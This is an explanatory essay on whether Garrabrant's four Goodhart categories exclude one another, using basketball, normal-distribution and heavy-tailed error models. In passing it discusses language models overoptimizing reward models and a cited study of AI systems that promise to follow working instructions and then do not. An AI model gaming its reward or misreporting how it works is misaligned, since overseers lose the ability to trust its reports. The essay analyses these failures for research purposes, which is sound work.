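# Whether the regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial Goodhart categories are mutually exclusive

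## The four categories and what it would mean for them to exclude one another

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure that has tracked some goal tends to stop tracking it once people start optimizing for the measure. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who formulated it in 1975 while discussing monetary policy. In *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017), Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that the adage covers at least four different mechanisms, which he named regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. A few months later, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) treated the four more formally and changed some of the definitions. Anyone who uses the scheme to diagnose a failure has to decide whether finding one type rules out the other three.

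### Two wordings of the law

In the early 1970s central banks began to set monetary targets, hoping to control inflation through the quantity of money. Goodhart recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018), an encyclopedia entry on his own adage, that each country tended to pick the monetary aggregate that had so far shown the most stable relationship with nominal incomes. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed to him most extreme for the aggregates that governments had chosen as targets. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that year, he remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". He meant it as a throwaway line and based it on only limited empirical observation.

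The version most people now know is shorter. In *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), which is about audit in British universities, the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Machine learning researchers also quote this version, and *On the strength of goodhart's law*, by Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi, starts from it. Goodhart wrote about a regularity that collapses and Strathern about a measure that gets worse, but both describe something that held before the optimization and no longer holds after it.

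Goodhart's explanation of the monetary case, which gave the law its name, already involves more than one mechanism. People controlled by a policy have a reason to adjust their behaviour to meet the target. The authorities want to show that they have met it, so they may change their own conduct or ignore manipulation they notice. Manheim and Garrabrant warn that their categories do not match what Goodhart originally discussed, so it would be a stretch to apply their labels to these two parts.

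### Goal, proxy and error

Garrabrant writes V for the goal, which is what the optimizer wants, and U for the proxy, which the optimizer pursues instead. (The 2018 paper calls them G and M.) The error, X, is the difference between them, so U = V + X. This equation is true by definition whenever the proxy and goal are on the same scale, so it doesn't explain why a proxy fails. Height is measured in inches, so to put it on the same scale as basketball ability, one can let U be the ability a scout would predict from a person's height, V the person's actual ability, and X the scout's error.

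People can act on a proxy by selection or by intervention. Selection means choosing among existing cases by their proxy value without changing them, as when a coach looks down a list of recruits and invites the tallest. Manheim and Garrabrant model selection with a set of possible states and a "regulator", the person who chooses the proxy and optimizes for it. Unable to observe the goal directly, the regulator sets a threshold c and admits only the states whose proxy value is at least c. Intervention means changing the proxy or something that influences it, as when the coach puts the recruits in thick-soled shoes. After an intervention, recruits with the same measured height may have reached it in a way that did not exist when the coach first noticed that tall people play well.

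### The four definitions

#### Regressional

Regressional failure occurs because the proxy is a noisy measure of the goal, so selecting for a high proxy score also selects for error. In the simplest model, X is random noise. A case with a very high U probably has both a high V and a high X, so V will predictably fall short of U. If V and X are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, the expected value of V is half of U. A case that scores 4 on the proxy therefore has an expected goal value of 2, and the other 2 points are expected noise.

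*Goodhart Taxonomy* illustrates regressional Goodhart with basketball. Height is correlated with ability and directly helps, but the best player when Garrabrant wrote was only 6′3″, and a random 7-foot person in their twenties would probably not be as good. A team that recruits someone on height alone should expect a player who is better than average but worse than their height suggests. Manheim and Garrabrant keep the definition of regressional Goodhart almost unchanged, and call it the most fundamental of the four categories because it affects every inexact measure.

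Some readers doubt that regressional Goodhart belongs under Goodhart's law at all. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a reader's critique of the post, argues that it fits neither wording of the law. If height and ability are imperfectly correlated but taller people are still better players on average all the way up, then height was a middling measure before the selection and remains one afterwards. The measure has not become worse, and the relationship has not collapsed.

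This is partly right. In the small model above, the expected value of V is half of U at every level of U, so the rule for predicting the goal from the proxy holds under any amount of selection. But the correlation falls from about 0.71 across all cases to about 0.32 among those whose U is more than two standard deviations above the mean. Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as a collapse, brought on by optimization, of the statistical relationship between goal and proxy. Regressional failure meets that definition if "relationship" means the correlation coefficient, but not if it means the prediction rule. The critic concedes that correlation usually drops when one looks at a narrower range, but doubts that Garrabrant had this in mind. Removing regressional failure from the list would reduce the question of exclusivity to three types, but Manheim and Garrabrant kept it, and participants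 in later disputes about the taxonomy mostly treat it as a member.

#### Extremal

Cases with an extreme proxy value may be very different from the ordinary cases in which people observed the correlation. The failure is extremal when selection reaches such cases and the correlation no longer holds there. Garrabrant's informal model is that patterns tend to break at simple joints, and the worlds in which the proxy U is very large form a simple subset. Such worlds may also be rare in nature, so the goal V could be low in all of them without disturbing the correlation in the full data.

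His example is Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8′11″ (2.72 m). Wadlow grew to that height because of a pituitary disorder, needed leg braces to walk and had little feeling in his legs and feet. A scout who extended the trend among ordinary tall people to 8′11″ would have predicted that Wadlow would be a superb basketball player.

Manheim and Garrabrant divide extremal failure into two kinds. In one, model insufficiency, the regulator has learned a simplified relationship that is roughly right in the region the data came from, but selection pushes toward a region where it is inaccurate. Suppose the goal follows the curve V = h − 0.1h², where h is some measurable trait, and the regulator has only seen values of h between 0 and 1. In that range the straight line V = h is never off by more than 0.1, so it is a reasonable approximation. At h = 10, however, the line predicts 10 and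 the true value is 0. The error arises because the regulator's model is too simple, not because the true relationship changes between the two regions. In machine learning this happens through underfitting, for instance when an engineer leaves out the higher-order terms of a polynomial because they are small in the observed data.

In a change of regime, the relationship between proxy and goal differs from one region to another. Manheim and Garrabrant write the goal as M + x when the proxy M is at or below a boundary a, and as M + y when M is above it. A regulator that has learned the correct relationship for the observed region can still go wrong past the boundary. The paper's examples include an instrument that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design tolerance, and the relationship between height and wind speed, which changes above the atmospheric boundary layer.

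The subtype isn't obvious in either of Garrabrant's examples. Wadlow looks like a change of regime, because a disorder rather than ordinary growth produced the last foot or two of his height. The human taste for sugar is easier to read as model insufficiency. Sugar was scarce in the ancestral environment and went together with nutrition and survival, so a preference for more of it worked well enough over the range people then encountered.

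Manheim and Garrabrant's equation for model insufficiency sets the proxy equal to the goal plus a second term, as does their equation for regressional failure. The equations differ in the second term, which is random noise in regressional failure and, in model insufficiency, a mistake that depends on the system's state.

#### Causal

The causal category changed most between the two texts. In *Goodhart Taxonomy*, the proxy is correlated with the goal but does not cause it. The goal may cause the proxy, or a third factor may cause both. The optimizer then raises the proxy in a way that does not affect the goal. The basketball example swaps the usual roles, with height as the goal and skill as the proxy. Someone who wants to be taller notices that good players tend to be tall and starts practising basketball.

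The person who wants to be tall has drawn a bad inference, but the 2018 paper no longer requires one for causal failure. Manheim and Garrabrant define causal failure as one in which the regulator's action causes the collapse, and they note that this requires neither uncertainty nor a wrong understanding of the relationships. For example, a regulator may use a good model of wind speed to decide where to build windmills, then build so many in one area that they alter the wind.

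They distinguish three cases by the place where the regulator intervenes:

- In metric manipulation the regulator sets the proxy directly, like a teacher who changes students' grades.
- In intermediary intervention he or she sets a variable on the causal path from goal to proxy, which cuts the link between them.
- In shared cause intervention he or she sets a variable that influences both.

Metric manipulation and intermediary intervention would also count as causal failures under the 2017 definition, because the proxy moves and the goal does not. Shared cause intervention is a causal Goodhart effect under the 2018 definition, but it is not a failure under the 2017 definition because it does affect the goal. Suppose the goal is V = C + A and the proxy is U = C + B, where C, A and B are independent and have the same variance. The correlation between goal and proxy is then 0.5, and all of it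 comes from C. If the regulator fixes C at some high value for everyone, both goal and proxy go up, but the correlation between them drops to zero, so the regulator can no longer use the proxy as a guide to further gains. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who trains general test-taking skill, after which the scores on two different tests are likely to correlate less than before; they stress that the overall outcome need not be worse. Whether causal failure excludes the other types can therefore depend on which definition is used.

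#### Adversarial

Adversarial failure requires a second agent with its own goal, W. In the 2017 model, W and V compete for common resources. If the agent knows that someone is optimizing U, it has an incentive to make high values of U coincide with high values of W, which stops them from coinciding with high values of V. In the basketball example, aspiring NBA players might lie about their height.

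*Goodhart Taxonomy* treats this as the primary mechanism behind the original law, and Goodhart's later work fits that reading. In *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) model the law as a prediction problem. An algorithm learns from clean data, and future agents who face its predictions then manipulate the inputs at some cost to themselves.

The 2018 definition of adversarial Goodhart is wider than the 2017 one. Manheim and Garrabrant include any collapse caused by an agent whose goals differ from the regulator's, whether the agent exploits the regulator's choice of measure or responds to an incentive the regulator set up. They add that agents cause these collapses "following any of the earlier paradigms", meaning regressional, extremal and causal failure.

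Put side by side, the 2018 definitions look like this:

| Type | What triggers the collapse | Who brings it about | Terms of the definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selection | Regulator | Statistics: noise in the proxy |
| Extremal | Selection | Regulator | Statistics: cases unlike the observed ones |
| Causal | Intervention | Regulator | Causal structure |
| Adversarial | Selection or intervention | Agent | Goals and incentives |

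Regressional and extremal failure have the same entries in the second and third columns, so only the statistics can distinguish them. Adversarial failure differs from the other three in who acts, and the agent may use any of the means in the other rows.

### Three meanings of "mutually exclusive"

Neither Garrabrant's post nor the paper contains a claim that the types are mutually exclusive. Announcing the paper in MIRI's *New paper* (2018), Garrabrant repeated his original wording, that there are "(at least) four different mechanisms", and the post offers ways of telling some of them apart. Different mechanisms can be exclusive in more than one sense, however, and at least three claims go under that name:

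- The episode claim: no episode of failure shows more than one type.
- The contribution claim: an episode may show several types, but no single contribution to the failure earns two labels.
- The definition claim: the definitions are logically disjoint, so that no possible contribution could satisfy two of them.

A "contribution" is a part of the failure that has its own source. Suppose a scout predicts from a recruit's listed height that he will score 20 points a game, and he scores 12. Three of the eight missing points are due to the two inches he added to his height on the form. The other five are due to his being ordinary in everything besides height that makes a good player. This episode involves both adversarial and regressional failure, so it refutes the episode claim. It is consistent with the contribution claim, as long as the three points are purely adversarial and the five purely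 regressional.

Manheim and Garrabrant reject the episode claim. They write, "These varied forms often occur together, but defining them individually is useful." *Goodhart Taxonomy* conflicts with the claim even more directly, since on Garrabrant's account regressional failure occurs whenever proxy and goal are not exactly the same. Any extremal, causal or adversarial failure of an imperfect proxy therefore comes with some regressional failure. Garrabrant also notes that an adversary may exploit extremal failure, because a few worlds with extreme proxy values are easier to manipulate than all worlds. Objecting to the taxonomy because real cases show several types at once therefore disputes a view that Manheim and Garrabrant never held.

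Someone who treats the types as exclusive when diagnosing a failure may stop looking after finding the first one. For example, a team that catches the recruit's lie and corrects his height on the form will still expect five points too many from him.

The contribution claim and the definition claim remain in dispute. The definition claim is stronger, because if no possible contribution can satisfy two definitions, then no actual one does. The contribution claim could be true even if the definition claim is false, since two definitions might overlap only in cases that never occur. One convincing example of a contribution with two correct labels would therefore refute both claims, but successfully sorting every known failure would support only the contribution claim.

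Hesitation over which category fits a case is weaker evidence of overlap than it may seem. In *A few thoughts on using the Goodhart Taxonomy*, a user of the scheme describes classifying one case as adversarial, then causal, then regressional, and finally adversarial again. The definitions may overlap there, but several effects may instead have contributed to the case, with the writer focusing on a different one each time, or the case may just have been hard to classify.

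The recruit who lied about two inches of his height is a better test. He lied to further his own ends, which makes the failure adversarial. He also raised the proxy without improving his basketball ability, which fits the 2017 model of causal failure. Garrabrant's one-line definition of causal failure doesn't specify who intervenes, so on a literal reading the lie earns both labels. The 2018 definition excludes the lie from the causal category by requiring that the regulator act. In a note on the teacher who changes grades, Manheim and Garrabrant explain that the example is causal on the assumption that the teacher is the regulator, and becomes a different case if the teacher is an agent. The act and its effect on the grades are the same either way. The two labels are kept separate by a stipulation about who acted, and one can accept that stipulation while doubting that it marks a difference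 in mechanism.

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* attributes the difficulty to the vocabulary of the definitions. Regressional and extremal failure (and perhaps causal) are defined statistically, while adversarial failure is defined in terms of agents, and it is hard to show that categories are exclusive and exhaustive when their definitions use different terms. The critic came to accept this mixture as the best one can realistically do, but the problem remains. "Noisy" and "brought about by an agent" do not contradict each other any more than "red" and "round" do, so the types can be exclusive by definition only where a definition also rules out the other types. The 2018 paper separates causal from adversarial failure in this way, by specifying who acts. Its distinction between selection and intervention likewise separates causal failure from regressional and extremal failure. It has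 no comparable clause separating regressional from extremal failure.

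## The case that the four are separate mechanisms

Garrabrant had already proposed a way to tell regressional from extremal failure in 2017. Each type in *Goodhart Taxonomy* comes with a note on how it relates to the others, and three of these notes amount to tests:

- Causal failure goes away if the optimizer samples cases that have a high proxy value instead of producing them.
- Extremal failure goes away in simple examples, such as two correlated variables with a joint normal distribution, while regressional failure remains.
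- Extremal failure can happen without any adversary.

The tests are the best evidence that the four types are separate mechanisms. If two of them were the same failure under different names, changing the conditions could not remove one and leave the other.

### Finding a high proxy value and producing one

In the earlier example, V = C + A and U = C + B share the cause C, and C, A and B are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Someone who wants a case with U = 4 can search the existing cases until they find one. That case probably has a high B, which doesn't help the goal, V, but it probably also has a high C, so the expected value of V is 2. They can instead take a case at random and raise B until U reaches 4. This leaves C and A unchanged, so the expected value of V is 0.

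V falls short of U by 2 points if they search for a high value of U and by 4 if they intervene to produce one. Two points come from noise in the proxy in both cases, so they are regressional. The other two appear only under intervention, so they are causal by Garrabrant's test. The test can therefore split a single failure into parts with different labels, as the contribution claim requires.

Garrabrant's example of a problem with no causal part is choosing between algorithms by their scores on some test inputs. Picking an algorithm doesn't change how well it performs, so causal failure cannot occur, but regressional failure still can. Suppose 100 algorithms are each right 80% of the time, and an engineer tests each on a different set of 400 inputs. The scores will have a standard deviation of two percentage points, so the best will be about 85%. On new inputs, the algorithm with that score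 will still be right 80% of the time.

Sampling removes the causal part of a failure, but the mistake behind it may still do damage in another way. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that a regulator with a wrong causal model gets causal failure by intervening, and extremal or worsened regressional failure by selecting. In one of their examples, keeping only the cases in which the variable C already has a given value brings the correlation between goal and proxy to zero, just as setting C to that value for everyone does. Setting C is a causal failure, but they write that selecting a fixed C resembles extremal failure because the regime has changed. Sampling on C therefore changes the category of the failure without preventing it. Garrabrant's test still holds if read strictly, because it concerns sampling cases with a high *proxy* value, and those cases still differ in C.

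The test also needs a comparison that an experimenter may not have made. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studies what happens when language models are optimized against a reward model, a second model trained to score their answers. It describes causal failure as a generalization of regressional failure. If informative answers tend to be both longer and better, the reward model may learn to reward length, and optimization will then produce longer answers that are no better. The paper adds that causal failure would behave much like regressional failure in its experiments. This is a good reason not to diagnose the type from a curve of scores alone, but a weaker reason to think that there is only one mechanism, because a further experiment could distinguish the two. It would compare answers that were long to begin with, which should be better than average, with average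 answers padded to the same length, which should not be.

### A normal distribution with an edge

To separate extremal from regressional failure, Garrabrant takes two correlated normal variables, U and V, and discards every point outside a large circle around the origin. The circle represents a limit on what is feasible, which need not follow the correlation. Someone who draws k points and keeps the one with the highest U will at first get higher values of both U and V as k increases. But as k goes to infinity, the chosen point approaches the point on the circle where U is at its maximum and V is 0.

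The post gives no figures, so suppose that U and V each have mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.8, and that the circle has a radius of 5. Without the circle, the expected value of V for a given U is 0.8U, and V varies around it with a standard deviation of 0.6. With the circle, V must lie between −√(25 − U²) and √(25 − U²). That range is widest at U = 0 and shrinks to the single value V = 0 at U = 5.

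| U | Expected V without the circle (0.8U) | Expected V with the circle | Lost to the circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.60 | 1.60 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 2.40 | 2.39 | 0.01 |
| 3.65 | 2.92 | 2.71 | 0.21 |
| 4.5 | 3.60 | 1.98 | 1.62 |
| 4.9 | 3.92 | 0.88 | 3.04 |
| 5 | 4.00 | 0.00 | 4.00 |

The expected value of V follows the straight line closely up to about U = 3, peaks at 2.7 near U = 3.65 and then falls to zero. The data give almost no sign of this fall, because only about one point in 5,000 lies outside the circle and discarding those points leaves the correlation at 0.80. The highest U has an even chance of exceeding 3.65 after about 10,000 draws, and of exceeding 4.9 after tens of trillions. With a circle this large, no real search would reach the U at which the expected value of V is zero, although a smaller circle would lower that U.

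At U = 4.9 the goal falls short of the proxy by about 4.0. About 1.0 of that is the regressional part, which would exist without the circle, and the circle causes the other 3.0. As U increases, the regressional part is always a fifth of U and never makes a higher U worse than a lower one. The part due to the circle is negligible at first but later outweighs everything gained by raising U. *Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Garrabrant, compares this difference to that between interpolation (estimating within the range of one's data) and extrapolation (estimating beyond it).

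A reader of Garrabrant's 2017 post doubted that regressional and extremal failure differ in kind. Garrabrant had listed "tails come apart" as regressional, but the reader would have called it extremal. The phrase means that the cases highest on one of two correlated measures are usually not the highest on the other. The usual picture is an elliptical cloud of points whose rightmost point is not its topmost point. The reader asked whether extremal failure was just the special case of regressional failure in which the ellipse is a circle.

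Garrabrant answered that extremal failure is distinct from regressional failure, but that the two cannot be completely separated because regressional failure is always present. Without the boundary, the points still form a rough ellipse, and the point with the highest proxy value is still usually not the one with the highest true value, V. With the boundary, weak optimization gives a high V but very strong optimization gives a low one, so optimizing harder becomes counterproductive rather than just missing the best point.

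In the figures, the plain normal distribution has regressional failure without extremal failure, so the two are different. The circle has both, which shows that extremal failure can add to regressional failure without replacing it. A case of extremal failure without regressional failure would complete the argument, but whether one exists depends on which of Garrabrant's descriptions of regressional failure we use. The curve V = h − 0.1h² from the previous section, with h as the proxy, contains no noise. If regressional failure requires noise, the collapse at h = 10 is purely extremal. Garrabrant's broader description covers every imperfect proxy, so under it this curve has regressional failure too.

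The normal distribution is itself only one possible benchmark. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), normally distributed error has only a weak effect, but among the top cases, error with a heavy enough tail makes the goal fall as the proxy rises, with no circle involved.

Papers that borrow the labels do not always apply the test. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) is about AI systems that promise to follow an instruction on how to work, such as reading files one at a time, and then don't. A rater who sees only the text of the promise cannot tell whether the system kept it, so a reward based on the text gives the system no incentive to keep it. The paper calls this regressional and explains the term as a correlation that "breaks at the optimum". In a plain normal distribution, where all the failure is regressional, a higher U always means a higher expected V, even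 at the optimum. By Garrabrant's tests, a proxy that breaks there also has another kind of failure. When a system learns to write better promises without changing what it does, the failure looks more like a causal one.

### Remedies that conflict

*Goodhart Taxonomy* also gives each type its own remedy, which suggests another argument for keeping them apart. Someone who faces only regressional failure should still choose the option with the largest proxy value, but expect less from it. In the example of the 100 algorithms, a second test on fresh inputs would correct the estimate from 85% to 80%, but the choice would not need to change. For causal failure, Garrabrant recommends sampling instead of intervening, or checking that the proxy really causes the goal. For extremal failure, he recommends choosing a high proxy value, but not one so high that it lies in a drastically different domain.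 One way to do this is quantilization, which picks at random from, say, the top 1% of options. Keeping the proxy secret may help against human adversaries.

The advice for regressional failure conflicts with the advice for extremal failure. Picking at random from the top 1% by U gives an expected V of about 2.1, with or without the circle. Without the circle, searching longer for the highest U does better, because expected V keeps rising without limit. With the circle, an unlimited search drives V to 0, so the random pick does better. Someone who can't tell whether the circle is present doesn't know whether to limit the search.

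This is a strong practical reason for having two names, but a weaker argument that the types exclude each other, because their remedies are not fully separate. Picking from the top 1% also reduces the regressional shortfall, which is a fifth of U and so shrinks when U does. The standard remedy for regressional failure, calculating the expected goal value for a given proxy value, works only if the optimizer knows how the two are related. Demski once claimed that Bayesian reasoning, which updates prior probabilities on the evidence, beats regressional failure. He withdrew the claim in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, writing that it does not do so fully.

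### Failing at once and failing later

A commenter on *A few thoughts on using the Goodhart Taxonomy* went further than Garrabrant and argued that regressional and extremal failure are mutually exclusive. In the commenter's view, a signal has regressional failure if it stops working as soon as someone optimizes for it. For example, an empty inbox is a decent sign that a person has dealt with their tasks, until they set up a filter that deletes all incoming email. A signal has extremal failure if optimizing for it works well up to some very high value and then stops working. For example, spending more time on exercise improves health until a person needs stimulants to replace the sleep they are giving up. A signal can't both fail immediately and keep working for a while, so it can't have both kinds of failure.

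The conclusion follows from these definitions, but the definition of regressional failure differs from Garrabrant's. In the plain normal distribution, the proxy never stops working, because each additional point of U brings another 0.8 of V.

The email filter is an intervention, and the failure is causal by Garrabrant's test. If the person installed no filter and just looked back at days when the inbox happened to be empty, they had probably dealt with their tasks on most of those days, so the failure goes away under sampling. Exercise is also something a person does, but here the failure remains under sampling, because we would expect people who already exercise so much that they need stimulants to stay awake to be in poor health. The commenter's two examples therefore illustrate the difference between causal and extremal failure, and have little bearing on regressional failure.

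If "fails immediately" instead means that the goal falls short of the proxy from the start, the two types no longer exclude each other. Regressional failure fits this reading, since V is expected to be only 1.6 when U is 2. But the goal can fall short from the start while the proxy is still worth optimizing for a while, as in the normal distribution with the circle.

### Tests in different vocabularies

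The circle example also supports Garrabrant's remark about adversaries, because V goes to 0 without a second agent. Manheim's follow-up post, *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, reviews regressional, extremal and causal failure but omits adversarial failure. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* also treats deliberate manipulation as a separate matter. It describes the models of 2022 as too weak for adversarial strategies and notes that its measured trends might break down once models can carry them out.

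So regressional, extremal and causal failure can all occur without an adversary, but a failure with an adversary may still be one of these. The complaint about mixed vocabularies in *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* applies fully here. Proving that regressional and adversarial failure exclude each other would require a premise such as "no agent ever causes random error", which is false.

Suppose one club's careless assistant measures the recruits' heights with random errors of about an inch either way. At another club the assistant is careful, but a rival has bribed him to misread the tape at random, with the same spread of errors. Both clubs pick their tallest recruits and are disappointed by the same amount on average. The joint distribution of measured height and ability is the same at both, so no statistical test could distinguish the clubs. Both failures fit the statistical description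 of regressional failure, but only the second involves an agent with a goal of its own. The second could be classed as adversarial instead of regressional, or as both. Garrabrant's tests don't settle which, because whether an adversary is present and whether the error is noise are different questions.

The same is true of the tests taken together. They depend on how the high proxy value came about, whether the goal still follows the old line at the extreme, and whether another agent is involved. The answers can vary independently, so these three yes-or-no questions have eight possible sets of answers, while the taxonomy has four categories. For instance, a rival might talk a coach into recruiting only people over 8 feet, and the failure would then be extremal but also involve another agent. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) describes the 2018 paper as separating cases without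 fully formalizing the problem, and the same is true of the 2017 tests. Each test can detect a type of failure and, in a fully specified example, can sometimes measure how much that type contributed. A partition also requires that no failure count as more than one type, and the tests do not guarantee that.

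## The case that regressional and extremal failure are one statistical effect

Ben Pace, who moved one of his cases between categories, came to suspect that regressional and extremal failure differ only in size. His post "Goodhart Taxonomy: Agreement" (2018) is about people who treat agreement as a proxy for good reasoning. In *A few thoughts on using the Goodhart Taxonomy*, a note on the same post, he paired regressional examples with extremal ones. Someone who looks for the people who agree with them most will tend to find people with the same background, such as a fellow economist who learned the same models, and the extreme case is an identical copy of oneself. People also agree more with someone who has power over them, and the extreme case is the dictator of a small country.

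Pace called the members of each pair "the same type of error, just with a whopping quantitative distinction between them". He kept the terms regressional and extremal because they lead to different advice. It helps to warn people against giving too much weight to agreement from those they have power over, but hardly anyone needs a warning against accidentally becoming a dictator. He put the boundary at the edge of ordinary experience, and admitted that it reflects facts about human beings rather than mathematics.

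The pairs are suggestive, but a critic can describe them differently. An identical copy might be an extreme case of shared background, or it might be a new kind of case that happens to involve a lot of shared background. A mathematical model removes this ambiguity because its builder decides how many sources of error it contains.

### What a high proxy value is made of

In *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (2023), Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa model a single source of error, X, that is independent of the goal V. The optimizer selects cases whose proxy value U is at least some threshold t. They describe this as the regressional case. Drake Thomas had come to think the usual picture, in which a higher U always brings more V, was too optimistic, because whether V rises depends on how quickly large errors become rare.

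If a case has U = 6, V and X must add up to 6, but they can do so in many ways. Because V and X are independent, the probability density of each combination is the density of that V times the density of that X.

If both parts are normal with mean 0 and variance 1, their densities are proportional to exp(−x²/2). The combination of 3 and 3 then has a density proportional to exp(−9), and that of 0 and 6 has a density proportional to exp(−18), so the even split is about 8,000 times as likely. In a normal distribution, each further point above the mean is less likely than the last. Among cases at least four standard deviations above the mean, fewer than 1% are at least five above it. A high total is therefore most likely to come from a moderate amount of each part.

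Now suppose that both densities are proportional to exp(−√x) for positive x. The joint density is then proportional to exp(−3.46) at 3 and 3 and to exp(−2.45) at 0 and 6, so the uneven combination is 2.8 times as likely. For a total of 100, a split of 0 and 100 is 63 times as likely as an even split. Each additional point lowers the density by a smaller factor than the one before, which makes one very large value more likely than two fairly large ones. A very high U therefore consists almost entirely of V or almost entirely of X.

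The same comparison works for any tail of the form exp(−xᶜ). Splitting a total of t evenly between the two parts gives exp(−2(t/2)ᶜ), and putting all of it into one part gives exp(−tᶜ). The even split is likelier when c > 1, less likely when c < 1, and equally likely when c = 1.

When V and X have the same heavy tail, a very high U is equally likely to come from either, so selection still finds a good deal of V. A small advantage for X changes this. In Thomas and Kwa's example, the tails have the same shape, but the 99th percentile of V is half that of X. As the threshold rises, nearly all the high scores come from X, and the expected value of V falls back to its average among all cases, so selection does no better than choosing at random. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart". One of them explained in the comments that the name echoes "catastrophic forgetting", in which a machine learning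 model loses one skill completely while learning another, and does not mean that the outcome is a disaster.

### The two theorems

Thomas and Kwa prove the results in their technical appendix, *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* (2023), and Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso restate them in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024). Both theorems assume that V and X are independent and that V has a finite mean.

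The theorem for heavy-tailed error has two further conditions:

- X is subexponential. If X₁ and X₂ are independent draws of X, the ratio of P(X₁ + X₂ > x) to P(X > x) approaches 2 as x grows. In other words, when the sum of two draws is very large, one of them has usually supplied nearly all of it. This is slightly stronger than being heavy-tailed. Power laws, lognormal distributions and tails like exp(−xᵃ) with a between 0 and 1 all qualify.
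- V has a sufficiently lighter tail than X. For some p greater than 1, tᵖ · P(V > t) / P(X > t) approaches 0 as t grows.

Under these conditions, E[V | U ≥ t], the expected value of V among the selected cases, approaches E[V], its average among all cases.

In the theorem for light-tailed error, V has no upper bound, and the ratio of P(X > t + 1) to P(X > t) approaches 0, so the tail of X is lighter than any exponential and does not fall in large jumps. E[V | U ≥ t] then grows without limit, however heavy or light the tail of V is.

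Two errors with variance 1 show why the theorems have opposite conclusions. One is normal. The other has the density 2/(π(1 + x²)²), which is a rescaled Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom. A proxy value U of 10 can come from V = 0 and an error of 10, or from V = 1 and an error of 9. For the normal error, values above 10 are about 15,000 times rarer than values above 9, so a high U is strong evidence of a high V. For the heavy-tailed error, they are only about 27% rarer, so a high U is weak evidence.

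This evidence becomes weaker as the threshold rises. At a threshold of 1,000, a case with V = −4 needs a heavy-tailed error of at least 1,004, and a case with V = 4 needs one of at least 996. An error of at least 996 is only 2.4% more likely, so selection hardly changes the distribution of V over this range. The proof of the first theorem uses this fact for values of V near the middle of its distribution, then shows that the remaining values contribute almost nothing. Very low values of V are rare and need an even larger error. Moderately high values need V and X to be large together, and values near t are too rare because V has the lighter tail.

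The table gives expected V for both errors when V itself is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The correlation between proxy and goal among all cases is 0.71 in both models. (With this V, the expected value above a threshold equals the density of U at the threshold divided by the share of cases above it.)

| Threshold t | Expected V, normal error | Expected V, heavy-tailed error | Share of cases above t, heavy-tailed error |
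|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 1.06 | 21% |
| 2 | 1.32 | 1.37 | 6.3% |
| 3 | 1.75 | 1.33 | 1.6% |
| 4 | 2.21 | 0.99 | 0.49% |
| 6 | 3.15 | 0.56 | 0.11% |
| 10 | 5.10 | 0.31 | 0.022% |
| 20 | 10.05 | 0.15 | 0.0027% |

With normal error, expected V keeps rising by about half a point for each point of t. With heavy-tailed error, expected V is slightly higher at first, because most of the errors are smaller than normal ones with the same variance. It peaks at about 1.40 near t = 2.4 and then falls towards 0, the average of V. Seeing this fall would not take a long search, since about one case in 4,500 has a proxy value above 10. A comparable collapse took tens of trillions of draws in the example of the normal distribution cut off by a circle.

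An error with an exactly exponential tail falls between the cases the two theorems cover. If X has a Laplace distribution (two exponential tails back to back) with variance 1, expected V in this model levels off at about 1.41. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar three-way result for goals that have a highest and a lowest possible value. As selection becomes stronger, V approaches its maximum with normal error, levels off above its average with Laplace error, and returns to its average with heavy-tailed error.

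### A fall without a change of regime

The heavy-tailed model adds only random noise, X, to the goal, V, so it is a model of regressional failure under Manheim and Garrabrant's equations. X has the same distribution whatever V is, and no boundary separates ordinary cases from extreme ones. Yet expected V rises and then falls as selection becomes stronger, the same pattern that was presented as extremal in the circle example.

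This weakens Garrabrant's test for extremal failure, which checks whether the failure goes away in a joint normal distribution. Switching to a normal distribution also removes any heavy tail. If the fall then disappears, the cause could have been a boundary or ordinary noise with a heavy tail, so a curve that turns down doesn't establish that the failure is extremal.

The fall in the heavy-tailed model may count as both regressional and extremal. The best straight line for predicting V from U is V = U/2. For proxy values between −3 and 3, which include about 97% of cases, the line is off by no more than about a quarter of a point. At U = 10 it predicts 5, but the true expected value is about 0.4. A scout who learned the line from ordinary recruits and applied it to an extreme one would be making the extremal mistake that Manheim and Garrabrant call model insufficiency.

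Under the current definitions, a single shortfall from a single source can be called both regressional and extremal. One could reasonably label the error by its source, which is noise, rather than by the scout's choice of a straight line, but the definitions don't contain that rule.

Pace's view that the two failures differ only in degree holds for heavy-tailed error, where raising the threshold is enough to turn a mild disappointment into a total loss of the benefit. It doesn't hold for normal error, because expected V keeps rising however far the selection goes.

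### Measurements of reward models

Whether real errors have heavy tails matters to developers who train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. They train the model to get high scores from a reward model, which serves as the proxy. They usually also penalize KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's output distribution has moved from that of the original model. They hope that a model that stays close to the original will not exploit errors in the reward.

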